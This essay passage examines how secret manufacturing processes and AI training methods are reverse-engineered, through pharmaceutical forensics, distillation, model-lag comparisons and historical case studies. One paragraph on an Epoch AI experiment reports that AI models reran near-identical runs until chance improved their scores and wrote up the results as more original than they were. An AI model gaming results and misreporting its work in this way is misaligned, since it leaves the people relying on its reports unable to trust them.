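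Vivitrol's beads contained traces of ethyl acetate and benzyl alcohol but no dichloromethane, the other solvent that manufacturers commonly use, which suggested that the maker had used ethyl acetate. Hua and colleagues also made beads with dichloromethane and found them rounder and more porous than Vivitrol's, which supported this conclusion.

The polymer in Vivitrol differs from the polymer needed to make it. Vivitrol's polymer chains had an average molecular weight of about 83,000, so Hua and colleagues started with a polymer of that weight. The chains in their finished beads averaged only about 48,000, because the polymer breaks down when it is mixed with the drug in solvent. They had to start with chains of about 141,000 to match Vivitrol. They also had to test different polymer concentrations, and the order in which they dissolved the ingredients also affected the chains.

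| | Vivitrol | Copy |
|---|---|---|
| Drug content (percent by weight) | 33.5 | 34.6 |
| Average weight of polymer chains | 83,118 | 81,381 |
| Median bead diameter (thousandths of a millimetre) | 79.3 | 78.9 |
| Porosity (percent) | 51.6 | 59.1 |
| Leftover ethyl acetate (percent) | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Leftover benzyl alcohol (percent) | 0.07 | 0.56 |

The copy released the drug at a similar rate to the original in laboratory tests, scoring 65.3 on a scale where anything above 50 counts as similar. But it contained eight times as much benzyl alcohol, so the two processes probably differed. Hua and colleagues did not test the copy in patients. They noted that American regulators approved more than 2,500 generic drugs between June 2017 and July 2020, none of which used beads of this kind.

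The 2022 review *Challenges and Complications of Poly(lactic-co-glycolic acid)-Based Long-Acting Drug Product Development* describes the reverse engineering of Bydureon, a diabetes injection. Some of the drug in it reacts to form by-products during manufacture and release, so a sample can contain substances that were not ingredients.

Impurities can also distinguish between known routes to the same compound. *Recent Contributions of Organic Synthesis to Forensic Science* (2026) describes a study by Ovenden and colleagues, who made the opioid fentanyl by two routes and found about 20 impurities specific to each. In a similar test with the drug MDMA, chemists could use impurities to tell three routes apart, while isotopes alone did not separate them clearly. Forensic chemists can make reference samples by each suspected route, but a rival studying an unfamiliar industrial process would have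 to guess the route first. A well-purified product also contains fewer impurities to compare.

Isotopes are forms of an element that differ slightly in weight. About 1 percent of carbon atoms are carbon-13, which is heavier than ordinary carbon-12, and the share depends on the source. Carbon from maize, for example, contains more carbon-13 than carbon from sugar beet. Chemical reactions also change the share, because molecules with the heavier atom at the reacting position usually react a little more slowly. Chemists burn about a tenth of a milligram of the sample and measure the isotopes in the gas this produces.

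According to *Process Patent Protection* (Jasper, Weaner and Hayes, 2007), a product's isotopic composition depends on the starting materials, the reactions, how much of its ingredients each reaction uses up, and how many atoms the final molecule contains. Suppose that molecules with carbon-13 at the reacting position react 1 percent more slowly. If the process uses up half of that ingredient, standard rate equations put the carbon-13 at that position about 7 parts per thousand lower in the product than in the ingredient. Averaged over a molecule with 14 carbon atoms, the drop is only 0.5 parts per thousand. If the process uses up 90 percent, the average drop is less than 0.2, and the measurement is uncertain by 0.1 to 0.4. Switching from beet sugar to maize sugar as a raw material could change the value by at least 6. An outsider who doesn't know the raw materials can therefore easily mistake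 a change of supplier for a change of process.

Manufacturers make the painkiller ibuprofen by two main routes. Roncone, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Stable isotope ratio analysis*, describe how Gilevska and colleagues tried to use isotopes to tell which route had produced each of 28 commercial samples. The samples fell into five groups by manufacturer. Two groups seemed to come from one route and two from the other, but this remained speculative because the producers would not disclose their processes or raw materials.

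Nuclear magnetic resonance can measure isotopes at one position in a molecule, which gives more specific evidence of how the molecule was made. One ibuprofen route adds hydrogen from hydrogen gas, which tends to contain little deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen. Acetti and colleagues found about 116 parts per million of deuterium at the relevant position in one group of samples and 166 in another, and assigned the two groups to different routes. They supported this by making a related compound in three ways. One sample had an unexpectedly high value and fitted neither group. The method can sometimes identify a step in the process, but not the temperature, the pressure or how the maker prepared its catalyst.

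### Proving that a competitor uses a patented process

These clues matter to the inventor as well as the copier, since the holder of a process patent has to show that a competitor is using the process. In a case that Roncone and colleagues describe, a company suspected that a generic antibiotic was made with its patented process. Chemists measured carbon and nitrogen isotopes in the starting materials and the antibiotic, and plotted the change as an arrow on a chart. The arrow's direction and length depend on the reactions and stay the same if the manufacturer changes suppliers. The arrow for the generic drug matched the one for the patented process.

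This evidence is much stronger than the ibuprofen results because the chemists could measure the starting materials. A patent owner can buy the finished drug in a pharmacy, but usually cannot buy the intermediates from a competitor's plant. Jasper and colleagues also had a commercial interest in the method, since Jasper was chief scientific officer of a division of the company that owned patents and patent applications covering it. Public funders have also taken an interest. CORDIS, the European Union's research database, describes a project called COUNTERPHARM that measured isotopes in drugs partly to help investigate patent infringement.

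When laboratory analysis can't establish which process made a product, the law may put the burden of proof on the accused maker. TRIPS lets countries do this when the patent owner has tried and failed to find out the process, or whenever the product is new. American law has a presumption of the first kind. The owner must show a substantial likelihood that the defendant used the patented process, and that the owner made a reasonable effort to find out which process was used. A laboratory report can help show both, even if it is inconclusive. The accused maker must then prove that it used another process, and TRIPS requires courts to consider its legitimate interest in keeping its manufacturing secrets.

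Such rules make a process patent more useful, but its owner still has to bring a case in a country where the patent is in force. If the product is an ordinary chemical that several known processes can make, the owner may be able to give the court little reason to suspect that a competitor used the patented one. Firms therefore have good reason to patent compounds and keep processes secret, as they reported in the surveys.

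If better analysis let chemists work out a whole process from a sample, process patents would be easier to enforce, but process secrets would be easier to uncover. Both changes would push inventors towards patents.

### AI and chemical analysis

Many mass spectrometry signals match nothing in reference libraries because nobody has measured a pure sample of the compound. Researchers now use AI models to help identify some of these compounds. The Analytical Scientist describes DeepMet, a model trained on the known small molecules in mammals' bodies. It proposes other molecules that probably exist. Researchers then look for them in mass spectrometry data, and have confirmed dozens of previously unrecognised compounds in the laboratory.

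*Enhanced Environmental PFAS Characterization Using a Virtual High-Resolution Mass Spectral Library* (2026) uses a neural network to predict the fragment patterns of fluorinated compounds that have no measured pattern. Strynar and colleagues had to work out compounds of this kind by hand. The researchers used these predictions to analyse eight commercial firefighting foams and groundwater from two places in Taiwan. They accepted a match if the mass agreed to within 5 parts per million and the fragment patterns scored above 0.7 for similarity, where 1 is a perfect match. These matches count as tentative candidates, the third of the five confidence levels. The score measures how similar two patterns are, so 0.7 does not mean a 70 percent chance that the identification is right.

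AI has so far helped more with describing products in detail than with inferring the processes used to make them. *Deep-Learning-Enabled SEM Image Segmentation Coupled with Laser Confocal Raman Microscopy* (2026) uses a model to analyse electron microscope images of beads that release the hormone drug leuprorelin, and a laser technique to map the drug inside them. The paper reports that the relationship between the manufacturing settings and the quality of the finished beads is still poorly defined, and that batches vary considerably as production grows. An AI model trained on the finished beads would need that relationship to infer the settings.

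A competitor does not always need the original process, however. Hua and colleagues needed only one that gave a sufficiently similar product. Chemists already use software that suggests routes to a given molecule, which could weaken a secret by making independent discovery cheaper, even if nobody learns the original process. In *The Secret Formula* (2025), the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke expects that a generative AI model could reconstruct a competitor's secret without having seen it. If the person using the model had acted properly, a court might treat the result as lawful reverse engineering.

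## How quickly software and AI models are copied

A chemist who wants to copy a process has to work backwards from a sample. Software is sometimes easier to copy, because a program is itself a set of instructions, and a rival with the right file doesn't need a laboratory. Which file a rival can get depends on where the firm keeps its secret.

### Where the secret sits

A rival who obtains the web company's source code has the whole ranking rule, perhaps with comments explaining why the team chose it. Customers who install a program have the same instructions in machine-readable form, which takes people a long time to decipher. If the company runs the program on its own servers, customers only send requests and see the replies.

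AI developers also have to decide whether to release a model's weights, which they produce by running training code on data across thousands of chips. Some keep the weights on their servers and sell access over the internet, while others let anyone download them. Downloaders can run, inspect and adapt the model, but they usually don't get the data or the training code. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, note that weights can reveal some of the techniques used to produce them, much as traces of solvent in the drug Vivitrol revealed part of how its maker produced it.

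Outsiders can learn a little even about a model that never leaves the server. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think they can partly infer a new model's design from its benchmark scores, its outputs and how long it takes to reply. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by the research group Epoch AI, infers from the speed of OpenAI's "mini" models that they plausibly have several times fewer parameters (weights) than the full models they come from. This is a rough guess about size, and it doesn't help a rival with the data or the training method.

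### A training trick and a chemical recipe

RAND uses "algorithmic insight" to mean a technique or piece of design know-how that makes AI systems better or cheaper to build or run. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list four properties that affect how hard an insight is to protect: its size, how many people need access to it, the medium that holds it, and whether outsiders can observe it. An insight's transferability and shelf life affect its value to a thief. The study does not discuss chemicals, but the same properties fit the catalyst recipe well enough for a comparison.

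| Property | Training trick for an AI model | Catalyst recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Sometimes a few sentences | Perhaps a page, plus years of operating experience |
| Access | Often many researchers and engineers | A few people, each of whom may know only some steps |
| Medium | Code, documents, messages and people's memories | Plant records, equipment settings and operators' skill |
| Observability | Ranges from obvious to invisible | Composition often visible in a sample, conditions mostly not |
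| Transferability | May work in many models | Usually tied to one reaction or a family of reactions |
| Shelf life | Weeks to years | Often years |

The transformer, the design behind most of today's large language models, depends on a mechanism that an expert can explain in a short conversation. Participants in a RAND workshop thought an idea like this could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Other insights are much larger, such as a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend, so a developer cannot count on its most important secrets being the easiest to protect. A chemical company has a better chance of that, because operators cannot pass on their feel for a reactor in conversation.

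Once OpenAI sold a model that reasoned at length before answering, every competitor knew such a model was possible. But a subtle change to the training procedure may leave no sign in the finished model. Its owner then cannot easily check whether a competitor is using it, just as a manufacturer cannot easily check which process a rival uses inside its plant. If the change is also easy to explain, it is protected mainly by the discretion of the people who know it.

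RAND consulted 20 specialists in AI research and security, and its study lists 44 ways an attacker might obtain an insight. The specialists rated both spying through people and exploiting weaknesses in a developer's staff and procedures as highly feasible for every level of attacker they considered. The study mainly recommends dividing the knowledge so that few people have all of it. The bakery brand Thomas's does this with its muffin recipe, but it does more harm to research teams, which work faster when they can discuss each other's results. Basic precautions cost little. The strictest include isolated, shielded workrooms and limits on researchers' travel and communication. According to the study, these would probably change how a company operates and might require government help. The worked example of secrecy and publication left out these drawbacks.

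How long a trade secret will stay useful is hard to estimate because the field moves so fast. From 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months, a roughly threefold improvement each year. At that rate, if a secret technique cuts the computing needed to train a model by 30 percent, a rival without it would reach the same efficiency in about four months through other improvements. The owner would have made other improvements too, so the technique might still be worth having, but it gives only a modest head start unless it saves much more computing or makes something new possible.

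A thief can run stolen model weights at once. A stolen training method is useful only after the thief trains a model with it, but it may then improve every model the thief builds afterwards. The study's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Anyone who had obtained this method before its inventors published it could have made each of their later models more useful.

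### How soon rivals followed

A small team of academics came fairly close to matching AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, according to Epoch AI. For some months after the release, outsiders knew only the broad outline of its design. The AlphaFold 2 paper gave the full architecture and training methods on 15 July 2021, and the academics published their own system, RoseTTAFold, the same day. On one measure of how well the predicted shapes matched the real ones, RoseTTAFold scored about 80 percent, against 90 for AlphaFold 2. The academics trained it for four weeks on 64 chips, which Epoch AI estimates was about half the computing that AlphaFold 2 required.

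The case is unusually clean because the academics had limited resources and lacked the unpublished details, but they narrowly fell short. A team ten times larger might have closed the gap sooner, or might have been held back by the same missing details.

Several developers produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI announcing its first, o1, in September 2024. Some used several times less training computation than o1. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its R1 model with about a tenth of the computation OpenAI used for o1, although the figure for o1 is a guess. Epoch AI has also heard by word of mouth that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reproduced the approach within about two weeks.

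These intervals start when a company announces a result. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so its real lead was probably longer than the public dates suggest. The announcement may also have shortened the remaining lead. Epoch AI compares this effect with the four-minute mile, because once one laboratory shows that something works, others put in effort they would not have risked before. Selling a product reveals that it can be made, even if the firm keeps the method secret.

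### Distillation

A rival that can't find out how a model was trained may still be able to train its own model on the first model's output, which is called distillation. The term originally meant training a smaller "student" model on the probabilities that a "teacher" model assigns to every possible next piece of text. It now also covers training on the teacher's finished answers, which are often all that paying customers see.

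DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. Epoch AI compares their scores on AIME and MATH, two tests of competition mathematics, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each piece of text, and R1 has many more parameters in total than active ones.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
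|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student model kept 97 percent of the teacher's score on MATH and 87 percent on GPQA. The smallest kept 86 percent on MATH but only 36 percent on AIME. The smallest model's GPQA score overstates its ability, because the questions have four answer choices and guessing would score about 25 percent.

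How much distillation reduces the computation needed for initial training depends heavily on the test. Epoch AI estimates a reduction by a factor of a hundred or more for the MATH benchmark, but only several times for GPQA. There is less evidence about broader ability. Olmo 3, an open model whose developers used distillation among other methods, beat the best open models of its size with about a sixth of the training text. People comparing GPT-5 with the smaller GPT-5 mini preferred the full model only about 56 percent of the time, but the mini models do much worse on some other tests, especially those that require a lot of factual knowledge. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the computation a developer needs several times over without sacrificing too much general ability.

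Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training on Claude's outputs. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. If each averaged about 10,000 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often a word), that is 100 billion tokens, or 25 times the roughly 4 billion that DeepSeek used to distil R1.

Data on this scale is cheap compared with research. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives prices that imply about 20 dollars per million tokens of output from Claude Opus 5.5, so 4 billion tokens would cost 80,000 dollars and 100 billion would cost 2 million. The actual cost would depend on the model and the mix of questions and answers, and a copier would also have to pay for training.

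Distillation is difficult to detect from the outside. Researchers have looked for words and phrases that appear unusually often in one model's writing and then in another's, and used them to draw a kind of family tree. One reading of such a tree is that DeepSeek switched from training on text produced by OpenAI's models to text produced by Google's. Epoch AI is unsure how strong this evidence is, and has also heard suggestions that Anthropic's models may have trained on data from DeepSeek's. Shared vocabulary could also come from text that both companies found on the web. Like isotope tests on ibuprofen, the technique sorts products into groups but doesn't prove how they were made.

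A developer can limit distillation by keeping its best model for itself or for selected customers, but it loses sales by doing so. Training on a model's outputs may also not be enough to match its reasoning ability. Nathan Lambert, a researcher cited by Epoch AI, argues that broad reasoning ability usually requires large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through its own trial and error. A follower would still have to build the practice tasks and pay for the trials.

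### Why copying may not close a tenfold gap

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI concludes that better ideas, copied ideas or distillation probably could not make up for a gap of that size.

The argument depends on one side benefiting more than the other, because a new technique that saves both sides the same proportion of computing leaves the gap between them unchanged. Poorer laboratories have good researchers and strong reasons to be efficient, but richer ones can run more experiments, pay more and hire the poorer laboratories' staff. Richer laboratories also read the work their poorer competitors publish, so ideas are copied in both directions.

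Copying also takes time. A follower that understood a new method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months for a training run, while the leader moved on. MiniMax and Zhipu AI both use much more computing on experiments than on their final training runs, so they still have to experiment to find out what works, despite what they learn from others. Distillation is the one method that clearly helps the follower more than the leader. If it cut the computing needed by a factor of three, a tenfold gap would shrink to a little over threefold.

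On Epoch AI's index of model capability, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150, with overlapping margins of error. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's training took about 11 times as much computation. Ordinary progress in training efficiency, at threefold a year, would account for a factor of about 1.7 over those five and a half months. The remaining factor of six or seven would come from published research, copying, Moonshot's own ideas and errors in the estimates. Epoch AI labels the GPT-5 figure speculative, so the errors could be large. Taken at face value, this rough comparison suggests that a follower with a tenth of the training computation can reach the leader's level about half a year late. The follower would still be behind, since by January OpenAI was selling GPT-5.2, which scored 154.

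### How far open-weight models trail

Open-weight models can be measured more regularly because anyone can test them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a proprietary model on public sale first reached a given score to when a developer released the weights of a model with the same score. The interval was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, and 95 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.

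On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337 on the index that Raschka used. The leading proprietary model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. An earlier Claude model had reached Kimi's score 93 days before 3 December. This lag was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. Customers could already buy access to Kimi on 23 October, so measuring to that date gives a lag of 52 days.

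Others have made similar comparisons. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects results on overall ability and particular skills. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses another general index, and *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 tests, eight of which have private questions.

| Comparison | How far open-weight models trailed |
|---|---|
| *How far behind is open-source AI?*, June 2026 | 2 to 3.5 months |
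| Raschka, best open-weight model, December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka, best American open-weight model (Amazon Ergo), December 2026 | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, overall ability, early 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, furniture assembly from photos, September 2026 | About 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public tests | 4 to 6 months |
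| *How far behind are open models?*, private tests | 8 to 10 months |

The longer lag on private tests matters for judging how well copying works, because developers can prepare for a public test, deliberately or not. Epoch AI thinks distilled models are especially prone to doing well on the tests they trained for and worse elsewhere, so the true lag in general ability may be longer than the headline figures. The comparisons also differ on the trend. In one, the gap is widest, at 9.8 months, with DeepSeek's V3 model in December 2024, while in another it is smallest around DeepSeek-R1, which came out a month later. A single release can evidently change these figures a great deal.

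Such a lag includes the follower's own research, training time and choice of release date, as well as the time spent copying. Proprietary developers may also have reached the same scores with private models well before they sold anything. Even so, a lead of two to ten months is short compared with the one to three years that managers in the Yale survey expected rivals to need to copy a major manufacturing innovation. The half-year head start assumed for an algorithm in the worked example looks about right for a whole AI model, and may be too long for a single technique.

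### Can AI find the same trick independently?

If AI systems could rediscover any training method for a few thousand dollars, keeping methods secret would achieve little. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that tested this. The researchers chose a recent technique called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. They then asked two AI models that had never seen the SDPO paper to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Each had 3,000 hours of AI chip time, worth thousands of dollars, and no internet access.

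On a generous reading, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain. The figure fell to 15 percent after adjusting for the fact that its method slowed training and excluding gains from rerunning the same experiment. It seems to have adapted methods it had already learned. According to the full report by Owen, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, which is effectively no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups made the results look more original than they were. A company that used them to search for a rival's secret would have had to check everything they reported.

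Epoch AI also tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which probably had the SDPO paper in their training data, and gave Fable 5 the paper's full text in a separate run. None of the three matched the original result. Reading about an algorithm therefore doesn't always make it easy for a rival to use. A published method still has to work with the rival's own code, data and settings, and that was hard for these AI models.

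The experiment tested AI working alone on one technique, and Owen and Bye stress how fast the models are improving. A competing laboratory has human researchers who read related papers, hear rumours and often know that somebody has already succeeded. For a method like SDPO, independent discovery by people at another laboratory is probably still the greater threat to secrecy.

### Rebuilding a program from its behaviour

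AI has been much more successful at copying existing software. In 2026 Epoch AI and METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, released *MirrorCode*, a test in which an AI model has to rebuild a whole program without access to its source code or the internet. The model can run the original program to study what it does. Its version must produce exactly the same output as the original on a set of tests, some of which are hidden from the model while it works.

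One program that AI has rebuilt is gotree, a toolkit for biologists with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 did it in 14 hours for 251 dollars. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and failed on an obscure command for editing dates. If an engineer costs 4,000 dollars a week, the human version would cost 8,000 to 68,000 dollars, and the AI's cost was 0.4 to 3 percent of that. A single run on another of the largest tasks cost 2,600 dollars, and the AI worked for 19 days without help.

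The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Opus 4.7 led with 56 percent of tasks solved and that every model failed on the most complex programs. Progress has been quick. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, reported the developers' estimate that leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30 percent, succeeding only on simpler programs such as a calendar tool. In a related test, Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026), models rewrite working programs in a different programming language. The best model in October 2026 scored just under 70 percent, averaging 46 dollars and three hours and twenty minutes per test.

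The programs that models must rebuild in MirrorCode are open source, so the models may have seen the code during training. Epoch AI checked for this and found that models rebuilt several programs that they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed to rebuild some that they had memorised. Epoch AI therefore thinks memorisation does not explain most of the results, but cannot rule out that it helped.

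The test is closest to the case of a firm that sells installed software. A customer can run the program as often as it likes, and a command-line tool's behaviour is exact enough to copy and check. Samuelson and Scotchmer thought the right to reverse-engineer was sound policy as long as the work was slow or costly. Reverse-engineering programs like gotree is no longer slow or costly, although a rival still has to find customers and support them.

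An algorithm is better protected when it runs on a server. A search engine's results depend on private data about pages and users, so a rival that matched its results for a million queries could still fail on the next one. MirrorCode compares outputs, so an AI can pass by doing the same job in a different way. If the valuable secret is a method that makes the program faster or cheaper to run, the AI's copy may not include that method.

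### What still costs money to copy

An open-weight model is nearly free to download but can be expensive to run. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would fill 3 terabytes, far more than the memory of a single AI chip, so most users will pay someone else to run the model. Costs fall over time, and Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer's own computer matched the leading models from a year or less before.

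Building a comparable model costs far more than copying an existing one. DeepSeek reported spending 5.6 million dollars on computing for the final training run of its V3 model, which made imitation look cheap. As Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, that figure excluded earlier research and experiments, and analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over 500 million dollars. Leading developers spend even more. Epoch AI, on its page *Our latest work*, estimates that Anthropic spent nearly 10 billion dollars on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 433 million in the whole of 2023. Much of that pays for serving customers, but a rival using the same methods would need customers and servers too.

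Some data is also hard to buy. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that proprietary developers could pull ahead by training continuously on feedback from their own users, which a competitor cannot download or distil. A company with few users would have to attract more before it could do the same.

Engineering remains a cost because somebody has to make a method work at scale. Epoch AI puts the pay of junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic at around 350,000 dollars a year, compared with 100,000 to 200,000 at DeepSeek. Researchers who change companies take their know-how with them, so high pay helps a firm keep its secrets as well as its skilled staff. A thief who has a training recipe but lacks the chips, data and staff to use it can still sell it to a company that has them.

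## Case histories of secret processes and algorithms

Case histories trace a secret from its invention to the day its owner loses it, which surveys and benchmark tests cannot do. For each case, the questions are how long the secret lasted, how it got out, how much it then cost to copy, and how much the owner earned. The cases come from rubber, dyes, fertilizer, cryptography and computing.

### Hancock's rubber machine

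In 1820 Thomas Hancock was making elastic straps and glove wrists in London and accumulating waste rubber. Freshly cut rubber sticks to itself but old surfaces do not, so when he minced the scraps and pressed them together, the mass fell apart. His *Personal Narrative of the Origin and Progress of the Caoutchouc or India-Rubber* describes the toothed wooden cylinder he built to shred the scraps. The handle became harder to turn, and when he opened the machine he found a solid ball, fused by the tearing, heat and pressure. His first machine held two ounces of rubber, and by the 1850s his firm's machines held up to 200 pounds.

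Thomas Hancock patented his elastic clothing in 1820 but not his machine for working rubber, which people later called a masticator. He pledged his workmen to silence, treated them well, and called the machine "a pickle" to mislead outsiders. When he set up a waterproofing works near Paris in 1828, he shipped dissolved rubber from England so that his French partners would not learn how he prepared it. He kept the secret for twelve or thirteen years, until a workman revealed it in about 1832.

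Copying cost little, because the idea was simple and any good engineering shop could build the machine. By 1835 several rivals could easily make rubber solution. Moser writes that they soon wiped out Hancock's profits, but Hancock's own account suggests the business survived well. The rivals wanted the solution for waterproof cloth, which Charles Macintosh, whose firm worked closely with Hancock, had patented in 1823. In February 1836 a court upheld the patent, and other infringers asked the firm not to sue. British patents then lasted 14 years, so this protection ended in 1837. Hancock still thought the firm did more business in 1838 than in any earlier year, despite a fire that gutted its Manchester works that summer. By then he had also patented a better way of spreading rubber on cloth.

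Hancock wrote nearly twenty years later and gave no profit figures, so his account shows that sales held up but not whether profits did. He also complained that later competitors learned other lessons cheaply from his patents and from workmen who left. His firm had discovered at great expense that grease, some dyes and sunlight ruin thin films of rubber. Badly cleaned cloth once spoiled goods worth 900 pounds.

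Hancock later uncovered the secret process that the American inventor Charles Goodyear used to cure rubber. Samples of Goodyear's cured rubber appeared in England in 1842. According to the Science Museum Group's short biography *Hancock, Thomas 1786*, Hancock suspected that Goodyear had used sulphur. He found that dipping rubber in molten sulphur made it resist heat and cold, and he filed for a patent in November 1843. Goodyear had not applied for a patent in Britain, so he lost the British rights to a rival who had started from a sample. Defensive publication is meant to prevent such losses.

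### Madder red

Turkey red was the European name for the bright red that Asian and eastern Mediterranean dyers got from madder root. The technique, which Moser dates to about 2600 BC in the Indus Valley, had no single owner. According to Cooper Hewitt, the Smithsonian's design museum, English and French textile firms were sending spies to Turkey and Greece by the eighteenth century, or hiring master dyers from there. The firms disliked the process they learned because it took so much labour.

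John Wilson, a Manchester dyer, obtained the method from Greek dyers in Smyrna in the 1750s. He won two awards for his red, but it was less durable than the imported kind. He decided that the process was worth no more to him than ordinary madder dyeing because it had so many operations to get exactly right.

Wertz, Quye and France (2017), in *Taking historical chemistry to the bench*, report that the French government published a method in 1765, but the industry did not grow as a result. Large-scale production in Britain began only in 1785, when Pierre Jacques Papillon, a dyer from Rouen, joined two Glasgow businessmen, one of whom was George Mackintosh. Papillon fell out with his partners within two years, and in 1790 he sold his method to a public body that promoted Scottish manufactures, which kept it secret for an agreed period and published it in 1804. The industry then grew, though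 its best years came only in the second half of the nineteenth century.

A dyer who had read the recipe still needed at least a month to make each batch. An iron nail in a wooden bucket could spoil the colour, and the alum, a mineral salt that fixes the dye, also had to be free of iron. The process was hard on cotton, so it needed the stronger yarn that Richard Arkwright's new spinning machines produced.

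Chemical analysis did little to help anyone copy Turkey red, which exists only on the treated fibre, where nineteenth-century chemists had no way to study it. Even after chemists learned to make alizarin, the main colouring molecule in madder, dyers kept the same basic sequence of oiling, treating with alum, dyeing and clearing. Synthetic alizarin and a better oil shortened the work from weeks to days. Wertz and colleagues tried to make alizarin from early patents, which contained instructions such as "boil the whole strongly for some time". Only a chemist who already knew what the reaction should look like could follow them.

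Buyers paid more for Turkey red long after the recipe was public. In 1875 the American retailer Montgomery Ward sold plain linen table damask for 50 cents a yard and a Turkey red version for 80 cents. Some of the difference must have covered the extra labour. Production in Scotland ended in 1936, when simpler red dyes had become good enough to compete.

### BASF's ammonia

In 1909 the German chemist Fritz Haber combined nitrogen from the air with hydrogen to make ammonia, the starting point for nitrogen fertilizers and explosives. Carl Bosch and the chemical company BASF spent the next four years turning this laboratory result into a factory at Oppau, which opened in 1913. The reaction needed about 200 times normal air pressure, a temperature of around 500°C, very pure gases and a good catalyst. Bosch (1932) recalled that osmium worked very well, but the world's supply was a few kilograms.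 Uranium worked too, but oxygen and water ruined it. BASF eventually settled on iron with small amounts of other substances.

BASF patented the process but kept part of it secret. According to Moser and Voena's *Compulsory Licensing* (2012), the company left critical information out of its patent application. When the United States entered the First World War, American firms received the legal right to use German patents for the war effort, and in November 1918 Congress confiscated all of them. BASF's patents therefore no longer blocked an American plant.

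The American government paid about 13 million dollars for a full-scale nitrogen fixation plant at Sheffield, Alabama, before it had a working method. The General Chemical Company had studied the published papers and patents, developed its own iron catalyst, and tested it in a small pilot plant in 1915 and 1916. Child said in a 1925 talk, *Recent Progress in Nitrogen Fixation*, that the Sheffield plant never ran satisfactorily. Officials had doubted the process from the start, and they spent another 70 million dollars on a larger plant nearby that used an older method.

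The missing knowledge came partly from Oppau, which was in the French occupation zone after the war. *First Steps* (Travis, 2021), a history of the American ammonia industry, reports that American officers visited in 1919 and brought back samples of the catalyst, probably without permission. Chemists at a government laboratory in Washington then developed a similar one. British visitors also took samples, and their company shared what it learned with an American partner of General Chemical. With this help and the experience of the failed plant, General Chemical and its partner started a plant in Syracuse, New York, in August 1921. It could make 9 tons a day, compared with about 300 at Oppau, based on Child's figure for its capacity. The Syracuse ammonia was at first too impure for use in refrigerators.

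In 1924 the Washington laboratory gave its results to any company that wanted them, along with a design for a plant making 3 tons a day. Several firms built one, but at that size none could make fertilizer economically. No American synthetic ammonia plant competed in the fertilizer market until late 1928, fifteen years after Oppau opened.

The difficulty of copying explains only part of that delay. Travis points out that America got plenty of nitrogen from Chilean nitrate, coke ovens and a rival chemical process, so its firms had less reason to hurry than firms in Europe or Japan. The long wait for a large plant is therefore weaker evidence about BASF's secrets than the failure at Sheffield, where engineers could not make the process work even though the government was willing to pay.

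After the war BASF refused to license the process, hoping to control the world market in nitrogen fertilizer, and this encouraged others to develop their own. By 1920 the Italian chemist Luigi Casale had a process that used much higher pressures, which made the equipment smaller. It turned 15 to 18 percent of the gases into ammonia in a single pass, compared with 5 to 8 percent at BASF. Casale sold licences to companies in Europe and Japan. By guarding its know-how, BASF slowed direct copying but also sent customers to its rivals.

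Casale's American company also considered buying a licence to the seized German patents. Its directors already had a process that worked, and wanted the licence "only as a measure of defense", in case somebody sued over Casale's own patents.

### What the seized patents taught American firms

Other German patents were more useful to learn from, though the benefits came slowly. The American government confiscated more than 4,500 chemical patents, and between 1919 and 1926 a foundation acting for it licensed 727 of them to 326 American firms. Moser and Voena used this episode to test whether access to foreign inventions encourages a country's own inventors or makes them lazy.

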